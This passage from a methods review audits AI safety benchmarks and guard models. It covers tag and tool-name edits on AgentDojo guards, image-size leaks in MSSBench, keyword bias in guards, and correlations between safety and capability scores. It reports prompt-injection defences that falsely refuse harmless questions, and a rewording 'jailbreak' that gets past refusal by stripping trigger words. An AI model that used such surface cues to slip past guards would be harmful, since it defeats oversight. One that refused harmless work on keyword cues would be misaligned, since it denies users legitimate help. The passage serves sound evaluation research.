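| TS-Guard | 31 of 321 | 33 of 547 | 3.62 |

All seven guards block tagged steps more often than untagged ones, but the two groups of steps also differ in the user's request, the history, the arguments and the risk. Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose Haiku for the paired test because it had by far the largest gap in block rates. The test can therefore show that a guard can be sensitive to a flag, but not how common this is among guards.

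They took eight safe and eight unsafe steps from each of AgentDojo's four domains, all with the tags. This gave 64 steps from 58 interactions. A hash of each step's identifier decided which steps to include, and they fixed the set before any guard saw an edited version, so they could not pick steps on which the edits happened to work. Each step then had five versions:

- the original
- a marker rewrite, which renames the INFORMATION tags UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT and keeps the text between them
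- an opaque alias, which replaces the tool's name with "tool_" and 12 meaningless characters, and keeps its arguments and the rest of its description
- both of these edits together
- a formatting placebo, which changes only the spacing of the data file that contains the step

The placebo is needed because any edit changes the exact text the guard reads, and a language model may react to that alone. An effect no larger than the placebo's is weak evidence that the guard relies on the flag.

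Haiku judged every version three times, which took 960 calls and cost $3.41. Demirkiran and Ernstberger shuffled the versions together within each round of calls. If they had run all the originals first, a change in the provider's service partway through could have looked like an effect of the edits.

For each step, Haiku answered whether the user's request was malicious and whether a third-party attack had diverted the agent, and it rated the action's harmfulness as 0, 0.5 or 1. A formula turned these outputs into a decision, and it could block a step only if Haiku answered yes to at least one of the two questions. A tag that marks outside text could plausibly influence the answer about third-party attacks.

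### Results for Claude Haiku 4.5

The table shows the change in blocking over all 64 steps. The counts of blocked calls and the last two accuracies follow from Demirkiran and Ernstberger's published percentages.

| Version | Change in blocking (points) | 95% range | Calls on safe steps blocked, of 96 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 51 | 73.44% |
| Marker rewrite | −8.33 | −15.05 to −2.49 | 35 | 81.77% |
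| Opaque tool names | +11.46 | 2.69 to 20.59 | 73 | 61.98% |
| Both edits | −2.60 | −8.99 to 2.99 | 46 | 76.04% |
| Formatting placebo | −1.56 | −6.78 to 2.78 | 48 | 75.00% |

With the placebo's effect subtracted, the marker rewrite lowers measured accuracy by 6.77 points and the opaque names raise it by 13.02, and both 95% ranges exclude zero. The same guard's measured accuracy on the same 64 steps differs by almost 20 points between the two edits.

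Haiku blocked all 32 unsafe steps in every call, whatever the version, so every change falls on the safe steps. The opaque names could not have raised the blocking rate on unsafe steps above 100%, but the marker rewrite could have lowered it and did not. On the safe steps, the blocking rate fell by 16.67 points with the marker rewrite and rose by 22.92 points with the opaque names. The safe steps are half of the 64, so the change over all steps is half as large, and accuracy rises by one point for every point that overall blocking falls. The unsafe steps probably gave Haiku stronger grounds for blocking than the wording of a tag, while many of the safe ones were close calls. On these steps, the edits changed how often the guard would interrupt harmless work, and there is no sign that they let an attack through.

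The effects come from a small number of steps. The marker rewrite lowered blocking on six steps and raised it on none, and it had no effect in the banking domain. The opaque names raised blocking on nine steps and lowered it on two. The effects had the same direction in all three rounds of calls, which makes chance a less likely explanation. However, the 64 steps were deliberately balanced, so they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect for AgentDojo as a whole. Haiku blocked 74% of all tagged safe steps in the initial screen, compared with 53% of the calls on the 32 safe originals here.

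The crude rule from the label-prediction test blocks a step if the step has the tags and the tool's name begins with a verb such as "send". Rewriting the markers removes the first condition, and replacing the tool names with meaningless ones removes the second, so a guard that followed the rule would block less after either edit. Haiku blocked less after the marker rewrite but more after the name replacement. It is therefore sensitive to tool names, but not in the way the rule predicts. Perhaps familiar names had helped it recognize harmless calls, or it treated meaningless names as a sign of risk.

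### Results for GPT-5.6 Luna and TS-Guard

Demirkiran and Ernstberger repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, a compact model from a different developer. Its blocking changed by 0.00 points after the marker rewrite and by +1.04 after the switch to opaque names. Relative to the placebo, the changes were −1.04 and 0.00, and every range included zero. Luna had shown a 10.48-point gap between tagged and untagged safe steps, the second largest in the screen, so an auditor who relied on that association alone would have suspected that Luna was reacting to the tags.

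The null result for the marker is weaker evidence than it looks, because Luna already blocked few safe steps. In the screen, it blocked only 11% of tagged safe steps. At that rate, it would have blocked about 3.5 of the experiment's 32 safe steps, and passing those too would have lowered blocking over all 64 steps by less than 6 points. To match Haiku's effect of 8.33 points, Luna would also have had to start passing unsafe steps. The result for opaque names is more informative, because Luna could have blocked many more safe steps and did not.

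Luna also shows why the flip rate misleads for guards of this kind. Comparing one original call with one edited call gives flip rates of 6.25% to 7.29%, but these are not evidence of even a small effect, because two calls with identical input disagreed equally often. No step went from three votes for one decision to three votes for the other under any edit.

For TS-Guard, Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran a compressed copy that always gives the same answer to the same input, so the flip rate is appropriate. The marker rewrite changed 3 of 64 decisions (4.69%), the opaque names 3 of 63, and both together 6 of 64. If this copy had followed the rule of tags and verbs, the marker rewrite would have changed 42 decisions. Of the three it did change, two moved in the direction the rule predicts and one moved the other way. This is good evidence that TS-Guard does not apply the rule, however well the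 rule predicts the labels. But an edit can still affect TS-Guard without changing its decision. The opaque names altered some part of its assessment on 14 steps, usually without changing the decision.

### The objection that an edit changes the meaning

A paired edit tests for a shortcut only if it leaves the correct answer and every relevant fact unchanged. Otherwise, the guard may be right to change its decision. For example, changing "delete the draft" to "delete the database" would flip a good guard's decision without showing that it relies on a shortcut.

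This objection applies to the marker rewrite, because UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT identifies a text's origin and INFORMATION doesn't. A guard might treat the new tag as evidence that the agent was warned about the text and continued with the user's task anyway, which would be a sensible ground for allowing the step. Haiku's lower blocking rate might come from this better information or from a learned association between INFORMATION tags and attacks, and the experiment can't separate the two. The objection also applies to the opaque names, because a real tool called "tool_" plus 12 random characters would deserve some suspicion.

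Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge both problems. They intended the edits to preserve the action and its label, but no human checked this blind. They therefore claim only that Haiku is sensitive to these exact edits, not that it relies on a spurious cue. The placebo controls only for a change in spacing, so it can't rule out that the edits changed the meaning.

A stronger version of the experiment would replace the tags with several names that differ in how much they reveal, including some that reveal no more than INFORMATION does. If blocking fell equally for all of them, the literal word would be the likely cause. If it fell only for the explicit names, Haiku would be responding to their meaning. People who had not seen the guard's decisions could also judge whether the right answer had changed in each pair.

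Part of the result holds even if the objection is correct. A developer who compares two guards on AgentDojo expects the scores to reflect differences between the guards. If renaming a tag changes one guard's accuracy by 8 points and barely changes another's, the comparison depends partly on a tag name that the benchmark's builders chose for convenience.

### Equalising image size on MSSBench chat

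The objection is weaker against edits to image size, the flag that predicts most MSSBench chat labels, because size has no bearing on danger. Barrios and Barrios letterboxed every image in the benchmark, fitting each one into a frame of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and padding the empty space. They then rescored four open models.

| Model | AUROC, original images | AUROC, letterboxed images |
|---|---|---|
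| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 0.860 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.859 | 0.846 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.6 | 0.659 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.658 | 0.754 |

The scores of the two models that rank the scenes best barely changed. If these models had relied mostly on image size, their scores should have fallen much further towards 0.5. They therefore do not depend on the leak in the files, even though it is large.

The two weaker models improved, mostly on the cases where image size agrees with the label. Removing a shortcut should have made them worse on those cases, and Barrios and Barrios had predicted larger drops there for at least three of the four models. Letterboxing must therefore affect small models in some way besides hiding the size, perhaps by changing how they divide a picture into pieces. A placebo, such as padding that leaves the differences in size intact, would help here too. Letterboxing also leaves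 a picture's proportions visible, so it does not remove every property of the original file.

Most commercial models return only a label, and repeating an evaluation on edited images costs money. Barrios and Barrios used a cheaper check for five of them, based on the 212 cases where the size rule gives the wrong answer: 42 safe scenes with large images and 170 unsafe scenes with small ones. A model that relied on image size would do worse on both kinds than on other scenes with the same label. The comparison has to stay within each label because 80% of the 212 cases are unsafe, so a model that often answers "unsafe" would score well on all of them combined.

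None of the five models showed a clear drop in accuracy. Their accuracy on the large safe images ranged from 1.1 points lower to 8.1 points higher than on other safe images. On the small unsafe images, it was 6.7 to 13.6 points higher than on other unsafe images. These results belong to the middle level of the ladder because the two groups of photographs may differ in difficulty, and an easy set of small unsafe images could hide some reliance on size. But together with the letterboxing test, they make it unlikely that size explains the models' scores.

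### Keyword bias in guards

Guards that read text may learn to react to particular words, and words are harder to edit than image size because they carry the meaning. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, began with the training data of WildGuard, a guard that classifies prompts as safe or harmful. They scored the link between each word w and label y as

p(w, y) × log(p(y | w) / p(y))

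which is high for words that are both common and much more frequent under one label. The five entries most strongly linked to "safe" were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Safe prompts in the training data tend to be questions, while harmful ones tend to be commands such as "Write a blog post".

The team then gave WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, random strings of words linked to "harmful". Both guards generally rejected more of the strings as the number of harm-linked words rose. As a control, the team used strings of words drawn at random from the vocabulary, which showed that the guards do not simply reject all nonsense. The correct verdict on a meaningless list of alarming words is less clear, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the guards are sensitive to vocabulary than that they make errors. Words linked to "safe" moved verdicts toward acceptance, and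 affected NemoGuard much more than WildGuard.

However, WildGuard does more than count keywords. In XSTest, a benchmark of prompts that are easy to misjudge, words linked to "safe" make up 36.2% of the harmful prompts and 29.4% of the safe ones. A system that counted these words would tend to get the labels backwards, but WildGuard catches 91.5% of the harmful prompts, and 98.4% of the prompts it flags are harmful.

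Tasawong and colleagues also tried to remove the bias without retraining. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, and subtracted part of the guard's response to the shuffled version from its response to the original. Applying the full correction to harm-linked words raised WildGuard's average precision on six benchmarks from 69.2% to 75.0%, but lowered its recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for safe-linked words raised recall slightly and lowered precision. Some of the guard's correct answers had depended on the same words as its mistakes, as one would expect if vocabulary carries real information about harm.

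A better way to test the effect of a single word is to compare it with a similar but neutral word. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, studied models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in text that a model reads. They built harmless prompts in three versions: unchanged, with a word common in attack data, and with a neutral technical term of similar length and grammatical role. The attack-linked word raised false refusals by up to 50%, but the neutral term did not raise them. This rules out the explanation that any unexpected insertion makes the models refuse, though the attack-linked word may still change what a prompt asks for.

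The position of a harmless question had an even larger effect. Li and colleagues put two exam questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, into one prompt. A Llama 3 model fine-tuned with a defence called StruQ refused 6% of the questions placed first and 90% of those placed second. Without the defence, the same model refused 4% of the questions placed second. Whether these refusals are errors depends on who asked the second question. If a user asked both, the refusals are wrong. If the second question arrived inside a retrieved document, a defence against injected instructions should ignore it, however harmless it is. Li and colleagues treat both questions as legitimate tasks, and on that reading the defence has trained the model to refuse a question because it comes last.

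False alarms and missed attacks can have the same cause. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that agents with this kind of defence training missed 73 to 86% of attacks that lacked the usual surface features and refused 25 to 71% of harmless content. It attributes both errors to training data in which keywords, positions and specialist terms correlate with the attack label. Standard tests would not reveal the missed attacks, because their synthetic attacks contain explicit markers.

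Detectors that read a model's internal activations have a similar weakness. *False Sense of Security* (2026) found that such detectors had learned instruction patterns and trigger words, and that simple methods based on short word sequences performed comparably. When *The Illusion of Intent* removed keywords from the test prompts, the AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. A detector with no useful information should score about 0.5, so a score below 0.10 means that it ranked the prompts backwards. The edit must have left something that reversed the ranking, so the size of the drop does not measure how much the detector had relied on keywords. The paper therefore also compares harmless and malicious prompts that share a vocabulary but differ in intent, which requires no deletions, and the detectors showed further weaknesses there.

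### Trigger words in AdvBench and HarmBench

Many developers use AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful prompts, to test whether their models refuse dangerous requests. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, counted the most frequent words and phrases in the two collections combined and found that openly incriminating language dominates, including "steal" and "without getting caught". They argue that real attackers seldom state their purpose this openly, because doing so is the easiest way to get refused.

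These trigger words matter because they give a model an easy reason to refuse, so a high refusal rate may show only that the model reacts to alarming vocabulary. They are not a leak in the sense of the earlier tests, because nearly every item asks for something harmful and there is no safe class for the words to separate from the unsafe one. For the same reason, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

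The collections also contain near-duplicate prompts. Golchin and Wetter measured the similarity of every pair of prompts with a language model that represents sentences as lists of numbers. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts had a near-duplicate at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% did at 0.99. At the looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K mathematics problems. HarmBench is much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at that threshold against 3.5% for its GSM8K sample. The comparison with GSM8K is rough, since short commands that begin with the same words can get high similarity scores even when they concern different things. But AdvBench is still too repetitive to ignore. After Golchin and Wetter merged prompts with a similarity above 0.9, only 207 were left, so a refusal rate over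 all 520 counts some requests several times and seems more precise than it is.

When Golchin and Wetter reworded the requests to remove the trigger words, ten models that had refused most of the originals complied with most of the new versions. They conclude that trigger words had driven the refusals more than harmful intent had.

That conclusion holds only if the new version is the same request in plainer words. If the rewording also disguises the request, the models may have failed because of the disguise, and any effective disguise would have produced a similar result whether or not the original contained trigger words. The paper gives reason to suspect this, since it also presents its rewriting as a jailbreak, a technique for getting models to comply with requests they should refuse. None of its experiments applies the same rewriting while keeping the trigger words, which would show how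 much of the effect comes from removing them.

The check that the meaning survived is also less independent than it could be, because GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged whether the answers served the original harmful purpose, using criteria written by GPT-4o. Golchin and Wetter compared the judge with human raters, which addresses the harmfulness of the answers. The comparison does not show that a reader without the original would recognise the reworded request as the same one, which a model has to do to refuse it.

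Even if the rewriting adds an attack, the result limits what we can conclude from the original scores. A model that refuses blunt requests and complies with disguised ones has a real but narrow ability, which is mainly what AdvBench and HarmBench test in their original wording. Supporting the stronger claim that the refusals depended on particular words, not on the danger of the request, requires an edit that changes only the words.

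## Testing whether scores across models track safety or something else

A benchmark can pass all the earlier checks and still give a misleading total. Suppose no flag predicts its labels and harmless edits change no system's decisions. If the items are hard to read, the models that read best will score highest, and the total will mostly rank models by reading ability. An auditor can't detect this from any single item, so they have to compare the scores of many models on many benchmarks.

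### Agreement and divergence in a table of scores

The auditor makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. Most studies use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when the orders are reversed. Benchmarks of the same construct should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and benchmarks of different constructs should correlate less (discriminant validity). The psychologists Campbell and Fiske, who set out this design in 1959, also looked for agreement that comes only from a shared method, such as multiple choice.

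The correlations below are invented. They describe one group of models that took two tests of danger recognition and two exams.

| Constructed example | Danger test A | Danger test B | Science exam | Maths exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger test A | 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Danger test B | 0.80 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Science exam | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Maths exam | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1 |

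The danger tests pass the convergent half because they correlate with each other at 0.80, but they fail the discriminant half because their correlations with the exams average 0.84, which is higher. A builder who published only the 0.80 would seem to have good evidence of validity.

The partial correlation shows how much agreement between the danger tests (A and B) remains once science scores (S) are held constant:

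partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AS × r_BS) / √((1 − r_AS²)(1 − r_BS²))

Here the partial correlation between the two danger tests, controlling for science scores, is (0.80 − 0.85 × 0.90) / √(0.2775 × 0.19), or 0.15. Among models with equal science scores, a high score on one danger test only weakly predicts a high score on the other.

### The correlation with general capability

This way of checking safety benchmarks against capability goes back to Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. They used this sum, which captured 70.8% of the variance, as each model's capability score. They then correlated it with scores on safety benchmarks,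 arranged so that higher always meant safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgement | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, answerable questions | Social bias | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −0.31 |
| BBQ, unanswerable questions | Social bias | −0.37 |
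| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability, and that these benchmarks probably measure capability rather than a distinct safety attribute.

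A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability may still measure safety, because a real safety property may improve with capability. A model that can't make out the rails in a photograph can't recognise that the user is standing on a railway track, so a sound test of danger recognition should favour models with better vision. Ren and colleagues partly accept this. If a benchmark captures a safety property and also tracks capability, they expect the property to improve as models do, and they advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist. This is sensible advice about what to work on, but it would apply even if the benchmark were perfectly valid. A high correlation shows only that we can't separate the safety property from capability using these models' scores. A low correlation doesn't establish validity either, since random scores wouldn't track capability.

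Sometimes a metric's formula shows that its scores partly track something other than the property of interest. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of a calibration error and a second term, p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. But p(1 − p) is 0.0475 for the first model and 0.24 for the other, so the more accurate model gets the better (lower) Brier score. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96 across chat models, while the calibration error alone correlated at 0.20. Comparisons of calibration across models should therefore use the calibration error alone.

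### Fifty-six benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both halves of the test to 53 models from 31 families, using 56 benchmarks (17 capability and 39 safety). They included only single-turn benchmarks with public, suitably licensed data, text in English or Latin characters, and automatic scoring, so the results don't cover agents or long conversations.

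Builders describe their constructs in many ways, so the team grouped benchmarks under shared labels such as refusal, bias or reasoning. The team then dropped eight benchmarks, leaving 48. On four of the eight, the best model barely beat the median one. On the other four, the team's ranking of three models disagreed with the ranking in HELM, an established suite from Stanford, and the scores seemed to depend on whether models followed the answer format.

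As in the constructed example, capability benchmarks correlated within the reasoning group and within the knowledge group, but correlations between the two groups were about as strong. Many safety benchmarks instead failed the convergent half of the test. For refusal, safety detection and bias, correlations between benchmarks within each group varied widely and were often near or below zero.

Weak agreement between bias benchmarks means that a good score on one is poor evidence of a good score on another. It doesn't show that any of them is badly made, because "bias" may cover several separate properties. Desai and colleagues compare such concepts to the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together.

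Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. For ethics, this confirms the result in *Safetywashing* with newer models and many more benchmarks. For bias, the clearest case is BBQ scored by accuracy, which on average correlated 0.15 more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues note that recent commercial releases often report this accuracy as their only measure of bias.

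The study also found the shared-method agreement that concerned Campbell and Fiske. BBQ's gender items agreed better with its own race items than with another benchmark's gender items, the opposite of what would happen if bias benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as such. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a score format predicted agreement about twice as well as sharing a concept (standardised effects aside, the regression weights were 0.275 and 0.138). When the team divided score formats only into language-model judging and everything else, the weight for format rose to 0.526 and the weight for concept vanished.

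These weights are hard to interpret because the concept a benchmark tests overlaps with its format. Most refusal benchmarks need a judge to read free text, while most reasoning benchmarks don't. The best evidence comes from SGBench's multiple-choice form, which tests refusal without needing a judge. Its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those of refusal benchmarks that use a judge.

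### Four benchmarks of agent safety

Single-turn benchmarks leave open whether the scores of agents behave any better. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024–25. R-Judge asks a model whether a stored record of an agent's actions is unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows instructions planted in its data, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the main comparison covers the other three benchmarks and 18 models. Four of the models show how much the rankings differ (higher is safer):

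| Model | R-Judge, harmless records passed | InjecAgent, attacks resisted | AgentHarm safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the worst R-Judge score. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is too weak to complete the task. The benchmarks target different behaviours, and Wang and colleagues did not expect their scores to agree. They argue that a developer could choose a different model depending on which score they used.

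Their results also show that a benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on the metric. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, the general-knowledge test, while the share of harmless records passed correlated at only 0.16. A model can pass every harmless record without any skill by never flagging anything, but to score well on balanced accuracy it must also catch the unsafe records. Reports of a capability correlation therefore need to name the metric.

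Some patterns found in small groups of models disappeared in larger groups. With seven models, the R-Judge and AgentHarm scores in the table had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the sets had correlations of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

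AgentHarm and a separate test of jailbreak resistance showed the strongest sign of convergence. Their scores correlated at 0.72 across 19 models after the team adjusted for scores on MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, so the capability those exams measure can't explain the agreement. Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation supports a claim about that compliance, not about safety in general. Both also use OpenAI models as judges, but replacing the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by Gemini lowered the correlation only to 0.67.

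The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance looks unsettled. It was weakly negative in *Safetywashing*, while Wang and colleagues found 0.08 among the 2024–25 models and 0.34 after expanding the group to 41. Their interval for the change between the two groups includes zero, so the rise may be chance. These correlations describe a particular set of models and need recalculating as new ones appear.

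### Item response theory and factor analysis

Totals discard information about which items each model passed. Item response theory, which Land and Bikel used to find wrong labels, keeps it. The common two-parameter version is their formula without the floor and ceiling, and the slope is called the item's discrimination:

chance of passing = σ(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it passes 73% of the time when the discrimination is 1 and 95% of the time when the discrimination is 3. An item with high discrimination therefore sharply separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it. "Ability" means only whatever makes a model more likely to pass, which on a refusal benchmark is a tendency to refuse.

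Factor analysis models the correlations between benchmarks as the result of a few hidden quantities, called factors. Each benchmark has a loading on each factor, which shows how closely its scores follow that factor. With a single factor, the predicted correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. In the constructed example, one factor reproduces every correlation to within 0.02, with loadings of 0.87 and 0.91 for the danger tests, 0.98 for science and 0.90 for maths. The data therefore give no reason to suppose that danger recognition is a separate trait in those models.

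Researchers have to interpret what a factor represents, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor across language models is often a proxy for model size. Psychologists developed these methods for people, who have nothing like a parameter count that predicts performance on nearly everything. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, so that size and ability aren't merged into one factor.

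Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, combined the two methods. They collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the abilities of the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They chose three factors, which most of their statistical checks supported, although one variant of one check favoured two.

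| Factor, as named in the study | Benchmarks | Scored by |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language-model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A trained text metric and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

The refusal factor is the easiest to interpret. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Desai and colleagues found the same inverse relation between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks. A model that became more reluctant to answer anything would score higher on HarmBench and lower on OR-Bench-Hard. Averaging all eight benchmarks would reward refusal several times and partly cancel that with penalties for refusal, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues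 recommend reporting distinct abilities separately.

The other two factors rest on only two benchmarks each, and their names are less convincing. Do-Not-Answer tests refusal of harmful requests, yet it falls under truthfulness. AdvBench consists largely of blunt one-line requests, so "contextual harm" is an odd description. The benchmarks in each group are scored similarly, however. Language models judge all four benchmarks in the refusal group, and string matching scores both in the contextual-harm group. Given the findings on score format, a shared scoring method is a serious alternative explanation for these factors. Rescoring the AdvBench answers with a language-model judge would test this explanation. If the scoring method created the factor, AdvBench should move towards HarmBench. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of the loadings, not validated constructs.

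### Two tests of HarmBench

Even a single benchmark may measure several traits. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined whether any dataset in HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford, measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Three of the four candidates were nearly useless for comparing current models because the models passed 92 to 94% of the items on average. That left HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%. The audit used 81 models and 398 HarmBench items: 199 direct requests, 99 requests with a longer context, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. A model passed an item only if two AI judges both gave it a perfect safety score.

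If one tendency drives the answers, a single ability score for each tested model should predict them. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and measured log-loss on the hidden answers (lower is better). The last column converts log-loss into the typical probability that a statistical model assigned to the actual answer.

| Abilities per AI model | Log-loss | Typical probability |
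|---|---|---|
| One | 0.470 | 62.5% |
| One, with a floor for each item | 0.322 | 72.5% |
| Three, by type of request | 0.258 | 77.3% |
| Seven, by type of harm | 0.255 | 77.5% |

The fair comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258. The 0.470 is probably due to trouble fitting the curves as well as a missing ability, since an even simpler one-ability model scored 0.330. The three-ability model performed best in all five random splits of the data.

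The copyright items explain much of the separation between abilities. The abilities for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.79, but copyright correlates with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends partly on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with judging whether a request is harmful. Without the copyright items, a two-ability model still does better than a one-ability model, but only slightly (0.278 to 0.293). That one-ability model was also of the type that had fitted badly before, so the evidence for scoring direct and contextual requests separately is much weaker than the evidence for scoring copyright separately.

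The other test compared developers. If HarmBench measured only refusal, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same overall tendency to refuse should be equally likely to pass each item. Stewart and colleagues sorted 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by estimated refusal and compared pass rates for each item within the bands. They set a cut-off by simulating 5,000 datasets with no developer differences, and 13 of the 398 items exceeded it. When they matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one item exceeded the cut-off.

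A constructed example shows how a mixed total can cause this. One model passes 90 of the 100 copyright items and 190 of the other 298. Another passes 40 copyright items and 240 others. Both pass 280 items, so they look equally strict, but any copyright item will seem to favour the first model. If one developer's models tend to resemble the first and another developer's tend to resemble the second, results on individual items will appear to depend on the developer until the auditor scores the two types separately.

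The drop from thirteen items to one fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The narrower abilities come from the same items being tested, so they can absorb a real difference between developers. Models from one developer also share training methods, which may have inflated the original count of thirteen. The result applies to HELM's scoring of HarmBench, and other judges or a looser pass mark could change it.

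The correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is consistent with this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296 HarmBench items, close to the 298 that remain when the copyright items are removed, so they may have left out the copyright items, which differ most.

### Models that share a developer

All these methods treat models as independent, but many models are versions of one another or learned from the same data. Suppose that two developers each release ten models, and that only one developer trains for caution. On each of two benchmarks, the developers' average scores differ by four within-developer standard deviations, in the same direction. Within each developer, scores on the two benchmarks are unrelated. The correlation across all 20 models is still about 0.80, because of the difference between the two developers.

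Resampling whole developers or model families, instead of single models, gives a more realistic confidence interval. For the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance, the usual formula for 19 independent models would give an interval from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Wang and colleagues resampled the eight developers and got 0.17 to 0.97. Two further models had failed to complete AgentHarm's tool tasks, and if both had turned out very safe, the interval would have included zero. Desai and colleagues resampled their 31 families and found similar patterns when they separately analysed models released before and after October 2024. These checks make it less likely that one family or one generation produced their results.

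Wang and colleagues found that models with similar exam scores differed in safety depending on who had made them. Within organisations, capability and safety had no consistent relation; the average correlation was −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. A correlation across the industry can therefore be a poor guide to how safety will change when one developer makes its next model more capable.

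## Repairing a benchmark whose labels leak

A builder who finds a leak can respond in several ways, from publishing one more number to having people label every item again. The easiest responses leave the items unchanged but change how readers interpret the score. Others remove, match or rebuild items so that the flag no longer predicts the label. Both approaches work only if the labels are correct, so if the builder computed them from the flag, the items need new labels.

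### Reporting the baseline and reweighting

Publishing the baseline next to the score takes almost no extra work. It shows readers what a system could score without making the judgement, although it doesn't remove the leak. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) give an example from outside safety in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They fine-tuned an open video model on 10,000 questions written with the templates of VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial reasoning about videos. The model's VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Someone who read only the first figure would conclude that the model had become much better at spatial reasoning.

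Reporting the baseline is enough when systems score well above it. On MSSBench chat, most of the commercial models score no better than a rule based on image size, so readers can see from the baseline that they shouldn't trust the scores, but they still have no better measure to use.

The builder can compute a new score by giving more weight to items on which the flag and the label disagree. Of the 600 safe photographs in MSSBench chat, 558 are small (at most 640 pixels on the longest side) and 42 are large. Of the 600 unsafe ones, 170 are small and 430 are large. If small and large photographs get equal total weight within each label, a rule that labels small photographs safe and large ones unsafe scores exactly 50%.

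This costs precision, because each large safe photograph now counts 13 times as much as a small one. When the weights w add up to 1, the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision is

effective number = 1 / Σw²

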